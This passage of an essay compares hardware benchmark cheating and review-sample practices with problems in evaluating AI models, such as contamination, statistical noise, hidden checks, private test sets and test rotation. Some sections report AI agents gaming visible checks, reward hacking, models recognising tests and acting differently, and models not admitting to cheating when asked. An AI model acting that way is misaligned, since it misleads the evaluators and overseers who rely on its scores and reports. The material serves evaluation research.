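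Futuremark could disguise a shader just by swapping two registers. AI evaluators have no equally clean way to disguise a question.

Testers can check whether a model has memorised a question by rewording it. If the question asks how many apples Anna has left after giving some away, they can change Anna to Ben and the apples to pears without changing the arithmetic. But a model that has memorised the original may still recognise the reworded question. Changing the numbers disguises it better but can also change the difficulty, since 20 × 30 is easier than 23 × 37. If the score falls, the tester has to work out whether the model had memorised the original or just found the new version harder.

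Writing new questions prevents a model from relying on memorised answers, but makes it even harder to match the difficulty of the original test. Testers can use other models as controls, as HardOCP used NVIDIA's card. If every model scores about six points lower on the new questions, the questions are probably harder. If one model drops by 20 points while its rivals drop by six, contamination becomes a much better explanation. This comparison won't work if all the models learned from the same leaked questions, which is quite possible because their developers all collect text from the web.

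Chance is a bigger problem than it was for hardware. If a model with true accuracy *p* answers *n* questions, the standard error, which is the typical size of the luck in its score, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With an accuracy of 50% and 100 questions, this is 5 percentage points. If a tester compares scores on 100 public and 100 private questions, the standard error of the gap between them is √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 points. By the usual 95% standard, the gap has to be about twice that size, or 14 points, to be distinguished from chance.

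| Questions in each set | Standard error of each score | Standard error of the gap | Gap that stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 7.1 points | about 14 points |
| 198 (the size of GPQA Diamond) | 3.6 points | 5.0 points | about 10 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 2.2 points | about 4.4 points |
| 8,500 | 0.5 points | 0.8 points | about 1.5 points |

The last row uses 1.5 points because Futuremark's margin of error was 3%, and 3% of a 50% score is 1.5 points. Futuremark could get that precision by running four short scenes on one computer. An AI evaluator would need about 8,500 public questions and as many private ones to match that, and experts charge a lot to write hard questions.

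NVIDIA's driver inflated its 3DMark03 score by 24.1%. If contamination inflated a model's score by the same proportion, a model with a true accuracy of 50% would score 62% on the public questions. A comparison of 100 public questions with 100 unseen ones would miss that 12-point gap more than half the time.

Rewording the same questions reduces the noise, because each question serves as its own control. Suppose a model gets the same result on both versions of 90 questions out of 100. Only the other ten can create a gap between the two scores, so the gap's standard error is √10, or about 3.2 points, and a gap of a little over 6 points would be distinguishable from noise. The tester still has to choose between reworded questions, which the model may still match to the originals, and new questions, which require a much larger set.

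For coding agents, a better equivalent is to add checks that the agent can't see, as CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests. Suppose an agent has to write a program that totals a shopping bill, and the visible check uses three items at £5 each. The agent could pass by making the program always print £15. A hidden check with four items at £7 would expose that without making the task harder for an agent that had written a proper program. This is very close to what Futuremark did with the registers.

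Futuremark couldn't read NVIDIA's source code, but an AI evaluator can often read a full record of the commands an agent ran and the files it changed. These records are too long to check by hand, so CAISI has several AI models flag suspicious runs for a person to review. CAISI found that the models made fewer mistakes when it gave them the intended solution.

CAISI also noticed from other testers' published records that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI had allowed it. CAISI now runs coding tests offline. This makes it harder for agents to look up answers, but it may understate how useful they would be at work, since programmers use the internet all the time.

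UK AISI has people review the records for all of its published capability results, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no cheating has inflated them. It can't rule cheating out, because a cheat that reviewers missed would look like an honest success. Models also didn't reliably admit to cheating when UK AISI asked them about it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

### Recognition that nobody programmed

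A graphics driver detects a benchmark because an engineer wrote code to look for it. Someone also had to write the list of benchmarks that AnandTech found on Samsung's phone, so the list was strong evidence of what Samsung had done.

An AI model may detect that it is being tested even though nobody intended it to, because its training data includes descriptions of AI tests and tests often look artificial. Developers also train models by trial and error, rewarding attempts that score well. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model sometimes finds a way to score highly without doing the task as intended, and the reward then reinforces that behaviour. Nobody has to write the cheat, so there is no list of benchmarks for a reviewer to find.

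If a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, it can be hard to say who is at fault, because the developer may have arranged it, may have noticed and done nothing, or may not know. Evaluators can avoid part of the problem by defining cheating without reference to intent, as SPEC does for compilers. CAISI's definition depends on whether the behaviour spoils the measurement, and UK AISI says its use of the word doesn't necessarily imply deception.

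Developers' own reports suggest that models recognise tests often enough to matter. Several of the system cards they published with new models in 2026 describe signs that a model recognised it was being evaluated, often a remark in the reasoning it writes while it works. Counting these remarks gives only a rough idea of how often recognition happens. UK AISI found that models often didn't mention their cheating in their reasoning, and they could also recognise a test without mentioning it. A remark also doesn't prove that the model would have acted differently if it had believed the situation was real.

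Evaluators can still learn a lot from a test that a model recognises, but a high score on a dangerous task is much stronger evidence about its ability than a low one. If an agent breaks into a test server and evaluators can see from the records that it didn't cheat, it has the ability, whatever it believed about the situation. If it fails, it may lack the ability, the tester may have used a poor prompt, or the agent may not have tried its best.

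Tests of behaviour have a similar problem, because a model may act differently when it recognises a test. Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8% shows that it readily cheats in at least some situations. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% is reassuring if the model behaves the same way in real use, but less so if it recognised Gray Swan's scenarios as tests. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which prevents models from memorising them, but a model could still notice that a scenario looks artificial.

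The best check would be to compare an AI's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, much as ExtremeTech compared 3DMark03 with real games. ExtremeTech could install the games itself, but an outside AI evaluator usually needs permission to see records of real use, because most of them belong to developers and their customers.

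## Does changing the tests keep them honest?

Outside evaluators can rarely watch a product in ordinary use, but they control the tests. If they change the tests often enough, a company gains less by tuning its product for one of them.

### AnandTech's moving target

In October 2013, after finding that many phones sped up for benchmarks, AnandTech's Shimpi and Klug explained how they meant to protect their reviews. They wrote that they kept changing their test suite. They had recently added a browser test called Kraken because they worried that browser makers were tuning for an older one, SunSpider. They also avoided tests that were easy to game, and they were giving every benchmark a private name.

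Renaming a test takes little work and leaves old scores valid, but it is only effective against phones that detect the test by its name. Switching from SunSpider to Kraken defeats any tuning specific to SunSpider, however it works, but older phones then have no Kraken score until someone runs the test on them.

AnandTech's own results had suffered little, partly because its suite included only two of the processor tests on the phone makers' lists. Shimpi and Klug thought publicity led phone makers to tune for a benchmark, so a site that makes a benchmark famous also makes tuning more likely.

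Graphics card reviewers face a similar choice whenever they update their list of games. The slow part is retesting the old cards. Suppose a reviewer compares 30 cards in 20 games at three resolutions, with three runs of each. That makes 5,400 runs. At three minutes a run, including loading, they take 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks. Adding one new game takes 13.5 hours. Reviewers can save time by dropping older cards from the charts, but people who own those cards are often the ones deciding whether to upgrade. RTINGS numbers the versions of its test methods, so readers can at least see when two scores come from different versions.

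For AI evaluators, creating new tests costs more than running them. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, has 326 private problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) limits a model to a million tokens (short chunks of text) on each. At $10 per million tokens, testing one model on all of them would cost at most $3,260, and nobody has to swap graphics cards as hardware reviewers do. But a typical problem takes a specialist several hours just to solve, whereas game studios supply hardware reviewers with new tests all the time.

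### What replacing a test does to the score

If a vendor specially tunes for two tests in a ten-test suite scored by geometric mean and gains 30% on each, its overall score rises by 5.4% (1.3^(2/10) ≈ 1.054). If the reviewer replaces one of those two tests with an untuned one, the gain falls to 2.7% (1.3^(1/10) ≈ 1.027).

The reviewer has to know which test to replace, though. Replacing one of the ten at random gives only a one in five chance of removing a tuned test, and replacing three gives only about a 53% chance of removing at least one. A renamed-copy test makes rotation much more efficient because it shows the reviewer which tests to replace first.

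Changing the tests also does more to discourage tuning that takes a lot of work. A phone maker can easily add another benchmark's name to a list, so rotating benchmarks won't discourage it for long. NVIDIA's hidden boundaries in 3DMark03 worked for only one camera path, so a new scene would have made them useless.

Changing the tests makes it harder to compare products over time. If a reviewer wants to know how much faster this year's card is than one from three years ago, the two cards need some tests in common. The easy solution is to keep some old tests in the new edition and compare the cards on those alone. Unfortunately, this can make the tuning count for more. If both tuned tests survive, they make up a larger share of the comparison:

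| Tests in the comparison | Lift from gaining 30% on two of them |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4% |
| 8 | 6.8% |
| 5 | 11.1% |
| 4 | 14.0% |

Vendors have had the most time to study the tests that carry over from an older suite. Half of the ten programs in SPEC's 2017 integer suite had already appeared in some form in its 2006 suite. One of them was xalancbmk, the program for which Intel's compiler had its special optimisation. That is only one case, and since half the suite was carried over, xalancbmk's survival could easily be a coincidence. SPEC doesn't offer a formula for converting scores from one suite to the next.

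A safer way to link two editions of a test suite is to run both on the same products. Suppose three cards scored 100, 120 and 150 on the old suite and score 80, 96 and 120 on the new one. Each new score is 0.8 times the old one, so a card that scored 200 on the old suite would probably score about 160 on the new one. If tuning had inflated that card's old score, the estimate will also be too high, and the reviewer would do better to retest the card.

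AI evaluators can't always do this, because a developer may withdraw an old model from its servers, while an old graphics card still works. But many models have already taken several benchmarks, and those overlaps can link one benchmark to another. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time. In its statistical model, a model's expected score on a benchmark is 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a developer tunes a model for one benchmark, its score on that benchmark will stand out from the rest, although it will still raise the model's estimated capability a little.

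Two scores on the same benchmark may come from different editions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives this as one possible reason its scores differed from OpenAI's. OpenAI used 180 problems from the November 2024 edition, and Epoch AI used 290 from the February 2025 edition.

### Who can see the questions?

A new question only protects against memorisation until the developer sees it.

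LiveCodeBench, a public test of programming, takes problems from contest websites and records when each one appeared. The tester scores a model only on problems newer than its training data. The problems are public once the contest ends, so outsiders can repeat the test. However, a problem from March that is new to a model whose training data ends in January may be familiar to one whose data ends in June. Comparing the two models fairly requires problems from after June, and there may not be many. The tester also has to trust what developers say about when their training data ends.

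LiveBench does something similar with questions based on recent contests, research papers and news articles. Its creators planned to replace the whole set about every six months and to delay publishing the newest questions. The developer of a tested model may still be able to see those questions before they are published.

The leading commercial models run on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, so a tester has to send each question there. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that the developer can log the questions, which could then end up in the training data of a later model. The log wouldn't include the answer key, but staff or a stronger model could work out many of the answers. Students who sit a secret exam like the SAT, the American college admissions test, pose much less risk because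 they forget most of the questions.

*Position* (2025) calls this kind of situation a mutual privacy problem. The developer wants to keep the model private and the evaluator wants to keep the questions private, but the model has to be run on the questions somewhere.

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a contest based on visual puzzles, splits its puzzles by who might see them. The second version of its benchmark has 1,000 public training puzzles and three test sets of 120 puzzles each. One test set is public. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a second, semi-private set, accepting that their developers could log the puzzles. It scores contest entries on the third, fully private set. Entrants submit programs that run without internet access, so the entrants never see those puzzles.

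Even a secret test set can leak information. In the first version of the test, contests between 2020 and 2024 reused the same 100 private puzzles and told entrants their scores. An entrant who changes one part of a program and sees the score rise has learned something about the puzzles without reading them. After thousands of entries, entrants have partly tuned their programs to the secret puzzles.

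Scale AI keeps the questions for its SEAL leaderboards secret, and according to Truong and colleagues it also blocks models that may have seen the questions through earlier testing. This deals with developers logging the questions during a test, but it can use up questions quickly. If a developer's first model has seen the questions, Scale needs new ones for the developer's second model, and it has to link the two sets so that the scores can be compared.

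In July 2026, NIST launched its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme. It invites outside organisations to supply unpublished datasets and developers to submit models, which NIST then tests on data that the developers can't see (NIST, 2026). The organisation that supplied a dataset has seen it, so NIST should be careful if that organisation also builds models.

AITE began with three tests. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny structures that trap single electrons), 10,000 on checking variations in human DNA, and 3,000 on spotting public emergencies in images. NIST says it will post the results of every submitted system and name the organisation behind it. That should make it much harder to test many versions in private and publish only the best, as Meta could on LMArena.

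So far the overview lists only one example model, which is open source. NIST promises in *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* to protect submitted models as sensitive government information, but the makers of the most valuable closed models may still not want to hand them over. NIST also warns that results on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones.

Epoch AI has tested AI models on its own office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe tasks such as designing a graphic and planning a research project, and they marked the results by the standards they expect of human colleagues. Epoch's staff can see the tasks, and so can whichever company runs the model. Epoch's normal work supplies new tasks, but some of its finished work is public, so a model would be more likely to have seen the answer to a task based on an old article than to one based on an unpublished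 project.

### When models get too good for the test

Evaluators also have to replace tests that have become too easy. A test is saturated when most good models score close to 100%, so the scores no longer show which models are better. The fourth and hardest tier of FrontierMath consists of research-level problems, and the leading models went from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them in 14 months.

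| Model | Tier 4 score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, July 2025 | 6.3% | 3 of 48 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

The first score comes from Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, though other accounts put the best score at the time at about 5%. The second comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and the third from its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported the last in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). By then AI had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

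Some of the final jump came from repairs to the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed another seven. If all 19 had been impossible to get right, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 62% on the old version.

The formula behind Epoch AI's index shows why a saturated test is uninformative. With *a* set to 1, a model that improves from 0 to 1 unit above a benchmark's difficulty raises its score from 50% to 73%. The same improvement from 4 units to 5 raises the score only from 98.2% to 99.3%. Each of Tier 4's 41 problems is worth 2.4 points, so the second improvement would probably not show up in a Tier 4 score.

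Once a test of dangerous abilities is saturated, meaning every new model passes it, the evaluator needs harder tasks to rule those abilities out. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) explains that METR made its tasks easier than real autonomous cybercrime or automated AI research. A model that fails the tasks therefore probably can't do the real work, but one that passes might or might not be dangerous.

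Removing easy tasks affects the average, too. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its office tests because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. If a model averages 65% on ten tasks and the evaluator drops one that the model scored 100% on, the average falls to about 61% even though the model is no worse. Readers who compare the two averages need to know that a task was removed.

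### Can outsiders check a secret test?

When test questions are secret, readers have to trust whoever wrote them. Truong and colleagues raise this objection to SEAL. Outsiders can't repeat its tests or examine the questions a model got wrong. Scale also sells training data to developers, so its secret questions might resemble data that some of them have bought, and outsiders can't check whether they do.

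FrontierMath shows that even honest evaluators can make serious mistakes with a test nobody else can read. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The revised version, released a month later, addressed errors in 42% of them. By then Epoch AI had been publishing scores on the faulty problems for more than a year. If the problems had been public, mathematicians would probably have found many of the errors sooner, but developers could also have trained on them.

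One partial solution is to publish a few sample questions. Epoch AI has released 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, along with records of how models tackled public ones, and METR publishes a small subset of its tasks. A sample is good at revealing widespread faults but often misses rare ones. If 42% of the questions are faulty, a random dozen will contain about five bad ones. If only 5% are faulty, more than half of such samples will contain no bad ones. The sample also has to be random, and an evaluator that picks its own examples will naturally choose ones it is proud of.

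An evaluator can also publish its questions once it has stopped using them. Regular rotation makes this easier, since retired questions no longer need to stay secret. To show that it hasn't changed the questions in the meantime, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of the question file before testing. This is a short code computed from the file's contents, and even a tiny edit would produce a different code. Readers still have to wait to see the questions, possibly until nobody cares about the models tested. Questions reused to link two editions of a test have to stay secret even longer.

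An outside auditor could read the questions without publishing them. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes as a consistent source of information on the quality of AI benchmarks. Later that month, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Epoch had rated one more benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed". Another four didn't provide enough information for a verdict. Eight benchmarks are too few to say how common flaws are, but it's discouraging that Epoch couldn't judge half of them. Epoch also makes its own benchmarks, which somebody else should review.

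In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, the blogger jonathanpgabor wants conference reviewers to spend time checking the test data itself, and concedes that this works against private benchmarks. Truong and colleagues suggest keeping the questions private while publishing what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. The SAT's owner, for example, keeps the questions secret but publishes studies of how well the scores predict college grades. AI evaluators could publish similar studies of whether a high score on a secret coding test predicts good work on real software.

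A mathematics benchmark can avoid secrecy altogether by using unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces one based on open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The problems can be public because nobody knew the answers when Epoch AI chose them, and anyone can run the check. But once a solution is published, it can end up in the training data of later models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems within about three months. Most subjects also lack a language like Lean that lets a computer check every step of an answer.

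### Evidence from fresh questions

Fresh questions can expose memorisation. Truong and colleagues cite a 2023 check in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the contest site Codeforces and none out of ten recent ones. If the two groups were equally hard for the model, the chance of all ten successes landing in the older group would be about 1 in 185,000. In 2024, LiveCodeBench reported a smaller gap for models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which did much worse on problems published after August 2023. OpenAI's models were steadier. These models are all obsolete, but the method still works on new ones.

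Holding back some questions doesn't always show whether access to the others helped a model. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and, before the 2026 revision, had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI used for scoring, along with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI held back, the opposite of what we would expect if access had helped. In the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. Epoch AI found neither gap statistically significant, but with only 20 held-out problems in Tier 4 and 53 in the easier tiers, a modest advantage could easily have gone unnoticed.

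Published work can also give away much of the answer to a secret question. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve a particular Tier 4 problem, but Epoch AI's preliminary analysis suggests that it had found a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the paper.

Models that score about the same on ordinary benchmarks sometimes perform differently on unfamiliar tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's capabilities index. Tuning for well-known benchmarks could explain this gap, but so could a real difference in skills that those benchmarks don't cover.

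The hardware evidence is weaker. Nobody seems to have run a fixed suite and a rotating one side by side for several years to see which attracted more tuning. AnandTech's results were only slightly inflated in 2013, but that may be because it had chosen good tests to begin with. Samsung also added new benchmarks to its list from one phone to the next, so it was willing to keep up with changing tests.

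Economic theory gives some support to keeping companies uncertain about how they will be scored. Truong and colleagues discuss a model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer in which the tester announces two possible sets of weights and then picks one at random. If the company knows its own strengths better than the tester does and dislikes risk, this can work better than any fully transparent scheme, because the company has to spread its effort.

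A reviewer could apply the same idea by keeping a pool of twenty tests and drawing ten at random for each edition. If a vendor tuned for two of the twenty, on average one of them would be drawn, raising its score by about 2.7%. To get the old 5.4%, the vendor would have to tune for about four. The reviewer would have to maintain twice as many tests and draw the ten after the vendor had finished the product.

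## What did hardware reviewers give up for early access?

A reviewer who chooses tests at the last minute still needs a product to run them on, and before launch day only the vendor and its partners can supply one.

### What each side gets

A graphics card vendor typically gives reviewers a sample, a briefing and a pre-release driver. Reviewers need the driver as well as the card because without it a PC may run the new card badly or fail to recognise it, as TechSpot (2025) explains. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5060 is up to 25% faster than RTX 4060*, reviewers of NVIDIA's cards traditionally had one to two weeks with the driver, so they could publish before the card went on sale.

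In return, the reviewer accepts an embargo, which may lift in stages. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3080 Unboxing & Preview*, for example, could show photographs of the card but "no performance results or hints of any kind". The site's performance review had to wait until a later date. Embargoes also benefit reviewers, because if everyone publishes at the same hour, nobody can win readers by skipping tests to be first.

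The vendor gets publicity that readers trust more than an advertisement. In *The ugly side of Nvidia*, Lal and Franco (2020) estimate that thousands of people bought a GeForce RTX card after seeing reviews by TechSpot and its partner, the YouTube channel Hardware Unboxed. They were guessing at their own influence, but even a small fraction of those sales would repay the cost of a sample.

A professional reviewer can usually afford a $300 card, but can't buy it two weeks before launch. Many readers look for reviews on launch day, and an outlet that misses it loses some of them. The FPS Review's *No GeForce RTX 5060 Review On Launch Day, No Driver* (2025) mentions lost views as one consequence of a late driver. A vendor can therefore hurt an outlet just by denying it early access. It doesn't have to bribe or threaten reviewers, because they already know this when they write. Nobody knows how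 often they soften a verdict as a result, since a reviewer who did so would be unlikely to admit it.

Some outlets have given up early access rather than accept the conditions. In 2018 NVIDIA began requiring a far-reaching non-disclosure agreement from anyone who wanted advance information. The German computer magazine c't and its sister site heise online never signed it. They test GeForce cards after launch, using ones they have bought or received from NVIDIA's partner manufacturers, according to heise online's *Nvidia significantly influences early tests of the GeForce RTX 5060*.

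### NVIDIA's email to Hardware Unboxed

In December 2020, NVIDIA told Hardware Unboxed that it would stop sending the channel its Founders Edition graphics cards, which NVIDIA sells under its own name. NVIDIA complained that the channel concentrated on rasterisation and largely discounted everything else the cards offered. Rasterisation is the fast method games mostly use to draw images, by projecting the shapes in a scene onto the screen. NVIDIA was promoting ray tracing, which simulates the paths of light and can look more realistic but takes much more computation.

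The ban was partial. According to a transcript of the email on the forum of the Swedish site SweClockers, the channel would still get pre-release drivers and press materials, and should ask NVIDIA's partners for cards. But NVIDIA also wrote that it might reconsider "should your editorial direction change", which made it unusually clear that Founders Edition samples depended on the channel's editorial direction.

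NVIDIA had a reasonable point about ray tracing, which was becoming more important, and a review that ignored it would have been incomplete. But Hardware Unboxed hadn't ignored NVIDIA's new features, and NVIDIA was even quoting the channel's praise on its web page for DLSS, its AI upscaling technology. Lal and Franco also defended the channel by saying that 99% of the games on Steam, the largest PC game shop, used only rasterisation. That figure probably overstates their case, because it gives a 2010 game that few people remember the same weight as a new one that millions play. Still, reviewers should be able to decide how much attention to give ray tracing and rasterisation without risking their next sample.

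Hardware Unboxed made the ban public on 11 December. Gamers Nexus pointed out that viewers would now suspect any reviewer who covered ray tracing of doing so under pressure, which was bad for both NVIDIA and reviewers. Linus Sebastian of Linus Tech Tips also attacked the decision. On 12 December, Hardware Unboxed said that NVIDIA had apologised and withdrawn the email.

*Nvidia's RTX 5060 launch and the erosion of independent GPU reviews* (Franco, 2025) alleges that in a private meeting in 2019, NVIDIA offered Hardware Unboxed money for favourable coverage of DLSS, and that the channel declined. TechSpot publishes written versions of the channel's reviews, so this is one side's account.

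### The RTX 5060 launch

NVIDIA put its $299 GeForce RTX 5060 on sale on 19 May 2025, when many reviewers were in Taipei for the Computex trade fair. Reviewers already had the cards, but heise online's *Nvidia launches the GeForce RTX 5060 in the middle of Computex* (2025) reports that NVIDIA would not give the press a driver until launch day.

A few outlets got the driver early by accepting conditions. They could test five games that NVIDIA chose, at 1080p with fixed settings. They had to turn on fourfold frame generation, which adds three AI-generated frames for every one the card draws. They could compare the card with the RTX 3060 and the RTX 2060 Super, two older cards that didn't support the feature, but not with its direct predecessor, the RTX 4060. The German games magazine GameStar accepted and told its readers that it hadn't been free to choose the cards, games or settings.

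The Japanese site Ascii.jp did include the RTX 4060 in its preview, so either the conditions varied or the site didn't follow them all. Its frame rates, which Tom's Hardware reproduces, show how much the settings matter. The table gives the RTX 5060's lead over the RTX 4060, first with both cards doubling their frames and then with only the new card tripling them.

| Game | Both cards doubling | RTX 5060 tripling, RTX 4060 doubling |
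|---|---|---|
| Doom: The Dark Ages | 17% | 62% |
| Cyberpunk 2077 | 26% | 81% |
| Marvel Rivals | 16% | 59% |

The official conditions were even more favourable, because they compared the card using fourfold frame generation with cards that lack the feature. When Hardware Unboxed could test the card freely, it found the card was on average 20% faster than the RTX 4060 across 18 games at 1080p, and only 8% faster in Star Wars Outlaws. That average is close to the first column of the table, so Ascii.jp's early test was useful when it treated both cards alike.

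Readers had to treat NVIDIA's own figures with similar care. *Nvidia’s RTX 5060 review debacle should be a wake-up call for gamers* (Hollister, 2025) reports that the company told journalists the card could run Cyberpunk 2077 "maxed out" at 148 frames per second. The fine print showed that the card drew the game at 720p and enlarged the picture, that AI generated up to three of every four frames, and that the test computer had a $599 processor. If AI generated three in four, the card itself was drawing about 37 frames per second. Generated frames make motion look smoother but don't make the game respond to the player any sooner.

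When Hollister asked at a briefing on 14 May whether there would be any reviews before the card went on sale, NVIDIA replied that units would be available from 19 May. Elsewhere it gave two explanations for the lack of early reviews. It told another journalist that it was concentrating on a driver that would be "available to everyone" that day, which was misleading because selected outlets were getting the driver sooner. It had also told TechSpot that launch-day reviews mattered less because the card wasn't aimed at enthusiasts who read reviews. This may be partly true, since many people buy a cheaper card as part of a ready-made computer. But someone with $299 to spend on a card has at least as much reason to read a review as someone with $2,000.

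Gamers Nexus made a more serious accusation, that NVIDIA had threatened to cut off the outlet's access to NVIDIA engineers unless it published charts comparing new cards using frame generation with old cards that lacked it. Gamers Nexus also said it had recordings of the calls. Hollister repeatedly asked NVIDIA about the accusation and got no reply.

The protests didn't restore early access for the next card. NVIDIA launched the RTX 5050 on 1 July with no review samples. TechSpot (2025) bought one several days later for a little over 500 Australian dollars and found it 3% slower on average than AMD's Radeon RX 7600, an older card in the same price range. AMD's 8 GB Radeon RX 9060 XT cost $50 more and was 44% faster. Anyone who bought the RTX 5050 in its first days did so without these comparisons.

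### Intel's ban on publishing benchmarks

In August 2018, Intel tried to restrict what anybody could publish, including people who had paid for their processors. It had released an update to its microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, to deal with a security flaw called Foreshadow. The update's licence said that users would not "publish or provide any Software benchmark or comparison test results".

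People running many customers' software on one server had good reason to want those results. To be fully protected, they also had to turn off hyper-threading, which lets each processor core work on two streams of instructions at once. The software company Red Hat had published measurements of how turning it off affected performance. Most tests showed losses of up to 30%, but the full range ran from a 30% gain to losses of over 50%, according to The Register's *Intel rips up microcode security fix license that banned benchmarking* (2018).

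Debian, a free version of the Linux operating system, withheld the update from its users because it found the licence unacceptable. The Register reported this on a Tuesday, and the open-source pioneer Bruce Perens accused Intel of trying to gag people. By Thursday, Intel had replaced the licence with one that allowed benchmarks. Intel said it had simplified the terms to make the update easier to distribute. It did not explain the original clause or apologise for it, according to bit-tech's *Intel backtracks on benchmark-banning microcode licence* (2018).

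The Register thought Intel wanted to hide the slowdown. Perens guessed that a lawyer had written the clause without understanding where the microcode would go. Whatever the reason, a reviewer who bought an Intel processor in a shop would have had to choose between testing it without the security fix and breaking the licence.

### Is the sample the product that customers get?

Reviewers who get a sample early also have to wonder whether it matches the ones in the shops. ASUS and MSI build their own graphics cards around NVIDIA's chips. TechPowerUp's *MSI and ASUS Send VGA Review Samples with Higher Clocks* (June 2016) reported that both companies had been sending it cards that ran faster out of the box than the ones customers bought. Customers could get the higher speed too, but they had to install the company's app and select it.

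ASUS said the setting on its press samples raised the boost clock, the speed the card aims for under load, by only 38 MHz. KitGuru's *Asus speaks out on 'modified' GTX 1080 press sample accusations* puts the performance gain at around 1%. That is below Futuremark's 3% margin of error, so a reviewer comparing benchmark scores could easily have missed it, though one reading the clock settings could have found it. The gain may still have helped vendors, because MSI and ASUS were selling cards with the same chip and a 1% lead could put one above the other in a chart. TechPowerUp also worried that vendors could use the same method to make review cards quieter or change how they managed power.

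*MSI defends GTX 1080, 1070 review sample BIOS hack* (bit-tech, 2016) reports that MSI defended what it had done. But within a week of the original article, MSI released software that gave at least two of its cards the higher speed by default, so customers who installed it got the speed that reviewers had tested.

A vendor can also send reviewers an ordinary unit and change the product later. Micron's Crucial brand did this with its P2 solid-state drive. The original stored three bits of data in each memory cell. By August 2021, Crucial was using the same name and model number to sell a version that stored four, which is cheaper but slower and wears out sooner. Tom's Hardware's *Unsavory Flash Swap* found that the new version transferred files at about a quarter of the original's speed and read data about half as fast in realistic tests.

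Part of the slowdown came from having fewer memory dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the data. A drive works faster when it can spread data over many dies at once. The original 500 GB drive had 16 dies, and the new one had four that each held four times as much.

A short test could have missed the new drive's slowest write speed. Drives like the P2 first put incoming data in a fast cache and slow down when the cache is full. Tom's Hardware wrote data continuously for 15 minutes to fill the cache, and measured its size as 24 GB on the old drive and about 135 GB on the new one. A test that wrote 50 GB would have filled the old drive's cache but not the new one's. Once its cache was full, the new drive wrote at 40 MB per second, so each further 100 GB would take about 42 minutes.

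Crucial replied, correctly, that the new drive met the specifications it had published at launch. Tom's Hardware had noticed at the time that those specifications were oddly low. Crucial rated the 500 GB model's write speed at up to 940 MB per second, but the review sample reached over 1,800. A much slower drive could therefore meet the specifications without matching the reviews. The specifications were a better guide to what buyers of the new drive would get, although readers tend to trust a measured result over a cautious specification.

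Tom's Hardware says that Adata had also changed parts in its XPG SX8200 Pro, and that Crucial had released a slower version of another drive, the BX500, the year before. Tom's Hardware also found that its original P2 contained an older type of memory than Crucial had told it, so there may have been a third version with a speed between the other two.

On 16 August 2021, Tom's Hardware put a warning at the top of its original review and advised readers to choose a different drive. The warning helps people who read the updated page, but not those who had already bought the drive or who read an uncorrected review on another site. Reviews of AI models can become outdated in the same way, because a developer can update a model on its own servers without changing its name.

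### Buying from a shop

The obvious remedy is to buy retail units, as RTINGS and Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests household goods, do. AnandTech's reviewers got the two Galaxy S 4 phones for their 2013 investigation from an American importer rather than from Samsung, so Samsung couldn't have specially prepared the phones or asked for them back. What Klug and Shimpi found in the software was also on customers' phones.

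An outlet that buys products at retail has to earn the money to pay for them, though it can recover some by reselling them. Its reviews also come out too late to help the earliest buyers, who have the least information.

A reviewer who bought one P2 at launch would also have missed the change, because the first drives in the shops presumably matched the sample. The reviewer would have had to buy another one later. Doing that for every product would be very expensive, but an outlet could do it for the products it still recommends, where an outdated review does the most harm.

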